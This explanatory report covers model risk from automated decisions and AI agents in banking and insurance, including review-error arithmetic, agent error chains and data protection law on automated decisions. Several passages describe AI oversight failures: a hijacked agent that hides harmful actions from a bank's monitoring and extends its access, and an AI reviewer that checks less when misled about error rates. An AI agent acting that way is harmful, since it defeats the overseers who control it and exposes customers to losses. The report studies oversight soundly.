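# Automated Decisions and AI Agents in Banks and Insurers as a Source of Model Risk

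## Models, model risk and degrees of automation

Banks and insurers use models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which claims to pay and which payments to block. A model is a quantitative method or system that turns input data into estimates, scores or decisions. Examples include credit scoring systems and software that flags card payments as probable fraud. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused.

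How that harm comes about depends partly on the degree of automation, which is how much of a decision, from recommendation to execution, happens without a person acting on that case. In some institutions an employee reads the model's output, looks at the case and decides. In others software carries out the decision, and the money has been paid out or the customer has received the refusal letter before any employee has seen the file.

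### What counts as a model

Bank and insurance supervisors agree on the core definition of a model but differ on how much it covers. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other bank regulators in April 2026, covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules that are not based on such theories. The British Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) uses a wider definition, which allows expert judgement as an input and qualitative outputs, such as the label "refer".

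Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises both banks and insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* divides a model into three parts, which take in data and assumptions, identify relationships among them, and present results in a form the business can use. Its definition explicitly mentions AI methods. When firms asked for a narrower definition, OSFI replied that this one was "intentionally broad".

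Model risk has two sources: wrong output and misuse of sound output. A model whose data cover only years of low unemployment, for example, will probably underestimate defaults once layoffs begin. As an example of misuse, suppose a bank builds a score to rank salaried applicants for small personal loans, and a branch starts using it for shopkeepers who want to borrow against their premises. The branch may make bad decisions even though the score is still accurate for the salaried applicants. The Federal Reserve warns that a sound model with accurate output can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

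The two supervisors define harm somewhat differently. The Federal Reserve refers to adverse financial consequences, and the Prudential Regulation Authority adds breaches of law and damage to reputation. Neither lists harm to a customer whom the bank wrongly turns down, though it can count indirectly if the bank broke a law or received bad press.

### The routine of model risk management

Model risk management means listing, rating, testing, approving and monitoring the models a financial institution uses. A bank that has built a new credit score would begin by entering it in an inventory. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects this inventory to include models under development and retired models, and to help show which models feed which others. If the credit score feeds the pricing of loans and the bank's estimate of future losses, an error in the score also affects both of those. The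 British principles do not apply to insurers, but the Canadian ones do, and they too make the inventory the foundation for the rest, according to Insurance Business' *OSFI imposes strict AI oversight rules on Canadian insurance industry*.

The bank then rates the model's risk. Materiality is how much depends on a model, given its purpose and the money or customers exposed to it. A bank can measure exposure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio, but purpose is a matter of judgement. The Federal Reserve lets a bank do little more with an immaterial model than keep track of it and monitor whether it becomes material. The model's own weaknesses, such as complexity, shaky assumptions or poor data, add to the overall risk. In Canada, automation also adds to it. The law firm Torkin Manes, explaining the guideline to clients, lists "level of autonomy" among the factors in a model's risk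 rating, alongside business use and the reliability of data. A score that a loan officer consults could therefore be rated differently from the same score fed directly into the payment system.

Validation is the testing of a model by people independent of those who built it. Validators check whether the design makes sense and whether the software follows it. They also compare predictions with outcomes, for example by checking whether about 4% of the loans that the score gave a 4% chance of default two years ago did default. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants validators to have no stake in the result, which a bank can arrange through separate reporting lines and incentives. Validation normally precedes first use, but the Federal Reserve accepts exceptions for urgent business needs, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring until it is validated.

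A named person or committee then approves the model for a particular use, sometimes with conditions, and must ensure that the developers make the changes the validators asked for. The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because customers, products and markets change. When performance declines, the bank can recalibrate the model, adjust its output or rebuild it. OSFI calls the risk that remains after all these controls residual risk.

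Every part of this routine examines the model as a whole. Validators do not review the individual applications that arrive afterwards. That is done by the person the Prudential Regulation Authority calls the model user, who relies on the output to make business decisions. Automation removes the model user from some or all cases, but the inventory entry and the validation report may look much the same as before.

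### Four degrees of automation

For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, asked firms how freely their AI agents act. The technology news site DIGIT, in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), describes the four degrees in the survey:

- Decision support: the system recommends or analyses, and a person decides.
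- Constrained execution: the system carries out actions itself, within rules that the firm has fixed beforehand.
- Conditional autonomy: the system acts on its own for the most part, but certain actions need a person's approval.
- Broad autonomy, which only 2% of firms reported: the system starts actions and carries them out with limited human involvement at the time.

The survey covered agents, but the degrees of automation apply equally to older technology. A scorecard from the 1990s that approves credit card applications by itself is an example of constrained execution.

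Three other terms describe how people are involved. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it acts and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person reviewing that case. A decision can be fully automated and still have a human on the loop. For example, when a fraud system blocks a card payment, nobody reviews the block, but an analyst may be watching the hourly count of blocks and may be able to switch the rule off. Switching it off helps later customers but not the one whose payment was already blocked.

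Decision support puts a human in the loop, provided the person does review each case. Constrained execution fully automates decisions inside the rules and usually sends other cases to a person. Under conditional autonomy, some actions within a single case need a person's sign-off and others do not. Under broad autonomy, decisions are fully automated, with at most a human on the loop. The four degrees are not a simple scale of human review, because a conditionally autonomous system can involve more sign-offs than a constrained one. It ranks higher because it has more latitude in what it does between sign-offs.

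Because one system can mix degrees of automation, it makes sense to classify each action rather than the whole product. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes this for hospital software. It grades each pairing of a task with an action, and draws a line at the point where software can act without a person authorising the specific case. The same line can be applied to lending with little change. The scale also includes a level for which the British survey has no separate category, in which software prepares an order ready to execute and a clinician confirms it. Banks are familiar with this arrangement from completed payment instructions that wait for a clerk to press a button. It meets the definition of a human in the loop, though pressing the button demands much less of the clerk than working out the payment would.

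British officials expect AI in finance to become more autonomous. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, describes a spectrum along which people move from being "operators", who use AI for defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor systems that act continuously within boundaries. The review suggests that the sector will move along this spectrum rapidly, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a conference in June that a human in the loop for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026).

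### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using software tools. *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026), by the software consultancy Caimito Agile Life, describes an agent as a model inside a software loop, with tools, permissions, memory and a stop condition. In the agents banks are now trying out, the model is typically a large language model, which takes in text and produces text.

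Suppose a bank gives an agent the goal of preparing a decision on a loan application under the bank's lending policy. The language model produces a plan: fetch the bank statements, work out the income, get the credit record, and compare everything with the policy. It then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the details to pass to it, such as six months of statements for this customer. Conventional software outside the model checks that the agent has permission and runs the request. The result returns to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose the next step. If the statements show two employers, the agent may request payslips, even though the plan did not include them. These steps repeat until the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit on steps, or arrives at an action that needs approval.

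The language model cannot make a payment itself. It produces a request, and the bank's software, using the bank's credentials, makes or rejects the payment. An agent with read-only access to statements can misread them, and if it can also release funds, that error can lose money. Safin and Balta (2026), citing earlier work by Feng and colleagues, distinguish autonomy from agency, the scope of what an agent can perceive and affect. A bank could widen an agent's permissions, and so its agency, without changing which actions need a signature. Safin and Balta add that firms in regulated settings must decide on both together, because a capable agent without oversight may breach accountability norms and one that is too tightly restricted is of little use.

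A credit score, unlike an agent, takes no action. An officer or a rule has to turn it into a loan. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, writing that agentic systems take consequential actions and do not only produce predictions. A chatbot's answer to a prompt may be wrong, and the error may be expensive, but nothing happens until the customer acts on it. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) likewise contrasts generative AI, which produces text, code or images from prompts, with agents, which plan, make decisions and carry out tasks.

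The same language model can be part of both a chatbot and an agent, and an agent can use a credit-scoring model as one of its tools. Errors in the credit score then become the agent's errors, even where the rules treat the two separately. US model risk guidance, for example, covers the scoring model but not the agent.

### One loan application at each degree

Dana, a hypothetical applicant, asks a bank for £12,000 over five years. She earns £2,100 a month and also moves £1,500 a month between two of her own accounts. The bank's system counts those transfers as income and records £3,600. The credit score based on that figure gives a 3% chance of default, but the correct figure would give 9%. The bank lends only below 5%, so the output supports approving a loan that the bank should refuse.

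Under decision support, a loan officer sees the score, a recommendation to approve, and Dana's statements. Nothing happens until the officer decides, so the officer can stop the mistake at any point before signing the contract. To catch it, the officer has to open the statements and recognise what the transfers really are. If the officer reads only the score, the mistake goes through even though a human made the decision.

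Under constrained execution, the bank has a rule to approve and pay any application up to £15,000 with an estimated default risk below 5%, and to refer the rest to staff. Dana's application meets these conditions, and the money arrives within minutes. To stop this, someone would have had to act weeks or months earlier. Whoever wrote the rule could have made it refer every case in which the applicant's stated income differs from the income the system computes, and the validators could have found the double counting in test files. An employee who monitors the approvals may notice that applicants' recorded incomes have become unusually high and halt the rule, which prevents later mistakes of the same sort but happens after the bank has paid Dana's loan.

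Under conditional autonomy, the agent gathers the documents and works out the income in its own way, so the double counting may be a one-off that does not show up in any average. If the bank requires an officer's signature before the agent releases more than £10,000, the officer sees the case just before payment and can still stop it. But the officer may be looking at the agent's summary, which lists income of £3,600, with the statements a click or two away. By then the agent has already run a credit search that other lenders can see and told Dana that her application looks good, both without needing approval. With a threshold of £15,000, the payment would not have needed a signature.

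With broad autonomy, the agent may even identify Dana as a likely borrower and offer her the loan without being asked. It then computes her income, sets the interest rate, issues the contract and pays out the money. A person on the loop could stop this loan only by noticing the error between decision and payment, which may be seconds apart. The first sign is more likely to be a missed instalment some months later, and by then the bank may have made many more loans on the same reasoning. Dana could report the error at any degree of automation, but people who have just received the loan they asked for seldom query it. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses has good reason to complain, but the bank never learns whether she would have repaid.

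Insurance claims can be automated to the same degrees, from a handler who reads the system's estimate and decides what to pay, to a system that pays or refuses by itself. In the latter case, the policyholder is the first person who can spot a mistake. Allianz uses seven specialised agents to automate claims for spoiled food, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The degree of automation depends on who, if anyone, has to release the payment, not on the number of agents.

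### Automation and complexity

More advanced technology does not necessarily carry more risk. A simple rules-based agent that is allowed to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting, according to an autumn 2026 framework for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight.

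A simple model can pose more risk than a complex one if nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect. A bank might have a rule that automatically refunds any disputed card payment below £50. The rule is easy to understand, but if an employee types 500 instead of 50 on a Friday evening, or fraudsters work out the limit, it will pay out wrongly all weekend. The language model that drafts the bank's letters about those disputes is far more complicated, and nobody can fully explain its output, but a clerk reads each draft before it goes out.

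The Federal Reserve and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both treat complex models as riskier, in the PRA's case partly because their outputs are hard to predict. Complexity mainly affects how likely an output is to be wrong and how hard the fault is to find, whereas automation affects how far a wrong output spreads before anyone can stop it. A bank can use complex models with little automation, or automate simple ones heavily.

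Official definitions of a model may not cover the refund rule. Under the Federal Reserve's wording it is not a model, because it uses no statistical, economic or financial theory, so a bank may never add it to the inventory or validate it. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider extending parts of the routine to rules that are both complex and material to business decisions. A one-line rule is not complex, so only the general expectation of documented management controls applies. Canada defines models broadly and includes autonomy as a factor in the rating, so its approach is more likely to cover the rule. A count of a bank's automated decisions based only on its model inventory is therefore likely to miss some of the simplest ones, which may be among the most frequent.

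## What theory says about errors, review and speed

A person who reviews a model's decisions will correct some wrong ones and overturn some right ones. We can calculate when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, and how quickly losses build up when nobody reviews the decisions.

### Wrong decisions left after review

Suppose a bank makes N decisions with a model whose error rate is e. Staff review a share r of the cases, chosen independently of whether the model was right. A reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability d and overturns a right one with probability f, for example by refusing a sound applicant.

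The model produces Ne wrong outputs. Reviewers see a share r of these and correct a share d of what they see, so Ne(1 − rd) remain. The model also produces N(1 − e) right outputs, and reviewers turn N(1 − e)rf of them into mistakes. The number of wrong decisions after review is therefore:

N[e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)rf]

If a model is wrong on 2% of 10,000 loan applications, a bank that uses it without review makes 200 wrong decisions. If staff review every case and change 1% of the model's correct outputs to wrong ones, they add 98 errors. If they also correct 60% of the model's errors, 80 of those remain and the total falls to 178. But if they correct only 30%, 140 remain and the total rises to 238, which is 38 more than without review.

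Review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when it corrects as many mistakes as it introduces, or ed = (1 − e)f. In this example, that happens at d = 0.49. The condition does not depend on the share of decisions reviewed, so if review adds errors on balance, reviewing a larger share adds more of them.

As the model improves, it gets harder for reviewers to reduce the number of errors. At an error rate of 0.5% there are only 50 errors, and reviewers with f = 1% spoil about 100 right outputs. Even if they corrected all 50 errors, the bank would end up with twice as many wrong decisions as before. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same balance for language models that revise one another's answers. If 95% of answers are right beforehand, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer that spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers adds more errors than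 it can correct. In one of the paper's tests on 500 arithmetic problems, a model that saw another model's worked solution corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones.

A bank cannot assume that its error rate is 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, it would need to check about 600 cases and find no errors. This follows from a standard statistical rule that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI output. To show that an error rate is below a chosen limit, the number of error-free cases needed is about 3 divided by that limit.

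### When one error costs more than another

The count gives equal weight to all wrong decisions. Suppose each model error is a loan that will default and lose the bank £5,000, and each reviewer mistake is the refusal of a sound applicant, which loses £400 in interest. With e = 0.5%, d = 0.6 and f = 1%, reviewers of 10,000 applications stop 30 bad loans and refuse about 100 good ones. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to about 120, yet the bank gains roughly £110,000 before paying the reviewers. In general, review saves money, before reviewers' pay, when edA exceeds (1 − e)fB, where A is the loss from a model error and B the loss from a reviewer mistake. At these rates, A has to be at least 3.3 times B, and in this example it is 12.5 times B.

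Human review can also reduce the number of wrong decisions but increase losses. An insurer's model might overpay 2% of claims by £50 each. Reviewers might correct 60% of these overpayments but wrongly refuse 1% of the other, valid claims, with each refusal costing £300 in complaints and compensation. Over 10,000 claims, they would save £6,000 but cause losses of £29,400.

Whether review is worthwhile can depend on whose losses the institution counts. The £400 in the lending example is the bank's loss. If each wrongly refused applicant also loses £2,000, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, B is £2,400 and review does more harm than good overall, although the bank's own accounts would still show a gain.

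Reviewers' time costs money, so it makes sense to review only the cases where review will help most. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for sending scanned documents to staff, based on the loss from an error, the cost of review and the errors that reviewers miss. Misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 deserves a check more than a misspelt word does. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) finds that when the number of reviews is limited, the best policy is to pick the cases with the largest expected saving. It also finds that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases reviewed.

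Suppose the bank in the first example can identify 1,000 applications on which the model is wrong 15% of the time. These contain 150 of the 200 errors. Reviewers with d = 0.6 and f = 1% correct 90 of them and change about 9 right outputs to wrong ones. That leaves about 119 wrong decisions, compared with 178 when the same people review everything. This works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well. Dana's application, which had an inflated income and a low 3% risk of default, would not have been among the 1,000.

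### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average and does not show whether errors occur singly or together. The double counting in Dana's application, for example, would affect every applicant who moves money between accounts. A reviewer may catch nearly all of these cases or miss them all, depending on whether they know the pattern. A bank with an average d of 0.6 could therefore correct every error in some months and none in others.

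Shared errors also make a second reviewer less useful. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors together catch 84%. If they miss the same cases, together they still catch only 60%. AI reviewers are especially prone to sharing errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents built on the same language model had a correlation of 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Buying from several suppliers may help less than a bank hopes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Both results concern forecasts, not credit or claims decisions.

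The value of d also depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose half of the model's errors are visible in the on-screen summary and half only in the original documents. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors visible in the summary but never opens the documents has a d of 0.4, below the break-even of 0.49. Telling this reviewer to concentrate harder would help little. Lonkar proposes showing the reviewer the original image next to the extracted figure, together with the rule that converted one into the other.

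Finally, d is likely to fall as errors become rare. If the model's error rate drops from 2% to 1% and the reviewers, who now find little to correct, slip from d = 0.6 to d = 0.3, the number of wrong decisions goes from 178 to 169. The model has halved its errors and the bank has gained almost nothing. There are several reasons to expect such a decline:

- People who look for something rare say "no" more often and miss more of it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that people who see the same low rate of errors can develop the same bias, so that averaging their answers does not remove it.
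- Checking stops being worth the effort. In Lijo's model, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it slips through. A sensible reviewer then stops checking once the error rate falls below about 0.85%. Above that rate, a better model shortens the checking but does not reduce the errors that get through.
- Pay gives less reason to check. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay is linear in accuracy, the minimum pay that sustains a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. Going from 2% errors to 0.5% would quadruple that lower bound. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains.
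- Skills fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system erodes the very abilities that oversight requires.

Yin and colleagues suggest paying reviewers a bonus for catching seeded errors, known mistakes that the employer plants among the real cases. The incentive then depends on how many mistakes the employer plants instead of on how often the model fails. The proof assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort, which leaves out professional pride and the fear of dismissal.

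Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the model too much, using an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test used one AI model that was given explicit costs, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how people behave. Other experiments have directly measured how often people detect errors.

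### Speed and time to detection

When nobody reviews individual cases, the loss from a fault is roughly the number of decisions the system makes per hour, times the hours until someone notices the fault and stops it, times the share of decisions that are wrong, times the loss on each wrong decision.

Suppose a clerk misunderstands a rule and settles ten claims an hour, 5% of them wrongly, and each error costs £200. If a colleague notices after two working days, the clerk has settled 160 claims and the loss is £1,600. Software that misapplies the rule in the same way settles 600 claims an hour. If somebody stops it after one hour, the loss is £6,000. If it runs from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, the loss is £360,000. To keep the loss as low as the clerk's, the insurer would have to stop the software within 16 minutes.

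The software did more damage than the clerk, although its error rate was no higher. An insurer can limit the loss by capping payments per hour or detecting errors sooner, but some faults stay hidden for months however closely staff watch. If a lender wrongly approves 40 loans a week and finds out only when borrowers miss instalments half a year later, it will have made 1,040 such loans by then.

### Errors over many steps

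An agent makes a chain of decisions within each task. If a task has 20 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 180 of every 1,000 tasks would then contain at least one error. For 95% of tasks to be free of errors, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

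It is doubtful that an agent's errors at different steps are independent. An agent that misreads a customer's income in step 3 will probably get the affordability calculation wrong in step 7. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of agents on software, computer and science tasks. In the two fields where they had labels for every step, the chance of a wrong step rose from 3.0% after a right step to 40.4% after a wrong one in one field, and from 5.3% to 58.1% in the other. Agents sometimes recover, and 30.5% of the runs with a mistake still completed the task.

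Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found in *APIFlow-Bench* that agents completed chains of subtasks more often than they would if success on each subtask were independent of the others. Multiplying the success rates on 20 separate subtasks gave an expected completion rate of 41% for the whole chain, but agents completed 74% of chains. The gap probably overstates how well agents correct themselves. The 74% excludes chains that no model completed, and including them lowers it to 61%. Graders also checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on, so an agent could pass without doing every subtask perfectly.

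The two findings are compatible if errors cluster. At 1% per step, 1,000 tasks of 20 steps contain 200 wrong steps. Independent errors would affect about 180 tasks, whereas errors in runs of five would affect only 40. More tasks would be entirely correct than the simple formula predicts, but the rest would go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern and treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. Multiplying the accuracy of each step is still valid if accuracy means the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, but an average over all steps does not measure that.

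The timing of the first error also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs and placed the original error, at the median, 18% of the way through, which is around the fourth step of a 20-step task. In 72% of the runs, the agents had seen evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who sees only the finished result of such a task therefore has to trace the error back through about 16 later steps, though the record may well contain the evidence needed to find it.

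### The arithmetic of approvals

Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every step. With 1,000 tasks a day, 20 steps per task and 30 seconds per approval, the approvals take about 167 hours a day, which requires 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks or other duties. If the bank provides only 150 hours, the queue grows by 2,000 approvals a day unless the staff spend less time on each.

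Reviewers would also encounter errors rarely, about once every 50 minutes if 1% of steps are wrong. If they mistakenly reject 1% of correct steps (f = 1%), they must catch 99% of the wrong ones to break even. This condition is too strict where a mistaken rejection only makes the agent try again, because that causes a delay rather than a wrong decision.

If reviewers approve only the actions that the bank cannot undo, say two per task, their work falls to about 17 hours and they can realistically spend several minutes on each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software development, proposes a similar division. If a decision is needed sooner than a competent reviewer could make it, the action should run within limits fixed in advance instead of waiting for approval.

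A bank can also use a second AI model as the approver, but the review formula still applies. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the right answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but did improve accuracy. Self-review helps some recent models much more than others. When models reconsidered their own choices in *SIRIS* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and made 10 new ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15.

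### A credit-risk model for one agent

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money lost if the borrower defaults, and the exposure, which is the amount owed at default. A £10,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 45% loss on default has an expected loss of £90. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, adapt this calculation to a single AI agent. They multiply the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the blast radius, meaning how many accounts, records or pounds the action can reach.

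The probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps that have consequences. This is the same formula as in the 20-step calculation, and it also assumes that steps are independent. The probability rises less than proportionally with the number of steps. At h = 1%, doubling the steps from 20 to 40 raises it from 18% to 33%. The monograph describes the rise as more than proportional, which contradicts the formula.

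Severity is the size of the harm times the share that the bank cannot recover. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then reversing it. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 0.1% chance (h) of a harmful action, and a harmful action costs £500 on each of ten accounts. If the bank detects 80% of such actions in time and can reverse half of those, it recovers 40% of the harm on average. The chance of a harmful action during the task is about 1.98%, so the expected harm is 1.98% × £300 × 10, or about £59 per task.

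Multiplying averages in this way can badly understate the loss, because one cause may worsen all the factors at once. An attacker who takes control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the bank's monitoring and extends the agent's access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where attacks affected 3% of sessions, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

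Irreversible harm differs from credit risk because capital, the money a bank holds to absorb unexpected losses, can cover the loss from a default but cannot retrieve leaked customer data. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if irreversible harm is large and likely enough, no amount of review or reversal can bring it within an acceptable limit. The bank then has to make the action impossible, for instance by withholding the permission it requires. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the action before it happens. An officer who has to sign before a payment leaves can stop it, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that the better such review works, the weaker their result becomes. Such review may not work well enough at scale. In their simulation, review still let through 6.6 irreversible events per 10,000 sessions, which is 660 a year for a bank with a million sessions a year.

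All of these figures are illustrative, because the authors chose the parameters themselves. They call calibration the main unsolved problem, since harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods. The single-agent model also leaves out two of the effects described above. It assumes that reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, however rare such actions become. It also has no equivalent of f, so review can only reduce harm in the model, and a bank that relied on it would never discover that its reviewers were adding errors.

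## When the law counts a decision as automated

A reviewer who approves every case without reading it corrects none of the model's errors, so the bank's losses are the same as they would be without a reviewer. Likewise, under data protection law in the European Union, Britain and California, a decision can count as automated even if an employee approved it. The customer then has rights that the bank may have assumed would not apply because it had a reviewer.

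### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can give her side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene.

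The word "solely" seems to let lenders avoid the rule by putting an employee between the score and the refusal. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions.

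The Court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. It held that "decision" includes the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. For the third condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

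The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the agency calculates it.

After SCHUFA, a refusal can count as automated even if an officer signs it. If officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the agency's score probably plays the "determining role" the judgment describes, even if the officers read each file and agree with the score for good reasons. However, the Court gave no percentage, and its argument about the gap in legal protection assumes a separate agency. A bank that builds its own score can explain it, so the argument is weaker in that case, and whether the decision is automated depends more on what the bank's officers do.

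Regulators had already published guidance on that question. A 2019 text by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office summarises its position and the European Data Protection Board's. Both regulators say that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise text among the member states omitted this change. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next. Article 22 applies as it stands until those talks produce a law.

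### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Firms may now make most such decisions if they inform customers and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive categories, which matters to life and health insurers.

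The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires firms to consider how far they relied on profiling to reach the decision, and lets the government settle particular cases by regulation. The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If a clerk could reject a recommendation but never looks at it, an intelligence service's decision would not count as automated, but a bank's would.

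The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), fills in much of the detail. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
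- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The test for meaningful human involvement applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody has looked at the cases outside the sample. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, so a human on the loop does not satisfy the test, and an account freeze that an analyst only monitors is still a solely automated decision. In one of the guidance's examples, a bank's software raises credit limits, and the decision lacks meaningful human involvement because staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

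The test does not cover software that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, because the ICO does not regard such software as making a decision. An automatic refund of any disputed payment below £50 may therefore fall outside the test, and it also falls outside the Federal Reserve's definition of a model. This exclusion would not apply to the rule that approved Dana's loan, because that rule depends on a score that evaluates her personal data.

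The ICO has looked at what reviewers actually do, though in recruitment, not finance. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their software only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager trained to review all candidates who studies those the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates have received solely automated decisions, but the successful candidates have not. A lender would have the same problem if its officers read the promising files and clicked through the rest.

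A bank cannot detect this from how often reviewers agree with the model alone. In the earlier example of a model that is wrong on 2% of applications, reviewers who correct 60% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its right outputs still agree with it almost 98% of the time. A clerk who never opens a file agrees 100% of the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) combines two warning signs, that reviewers routinely agree with the model and that they cannot show they assessed its outputs. The 2026 draft tells firms to record how the person was involved, though a name and a time alone would prove little.

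The draft may still change. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also due, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

### California's three-part test

California's rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) explains that a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

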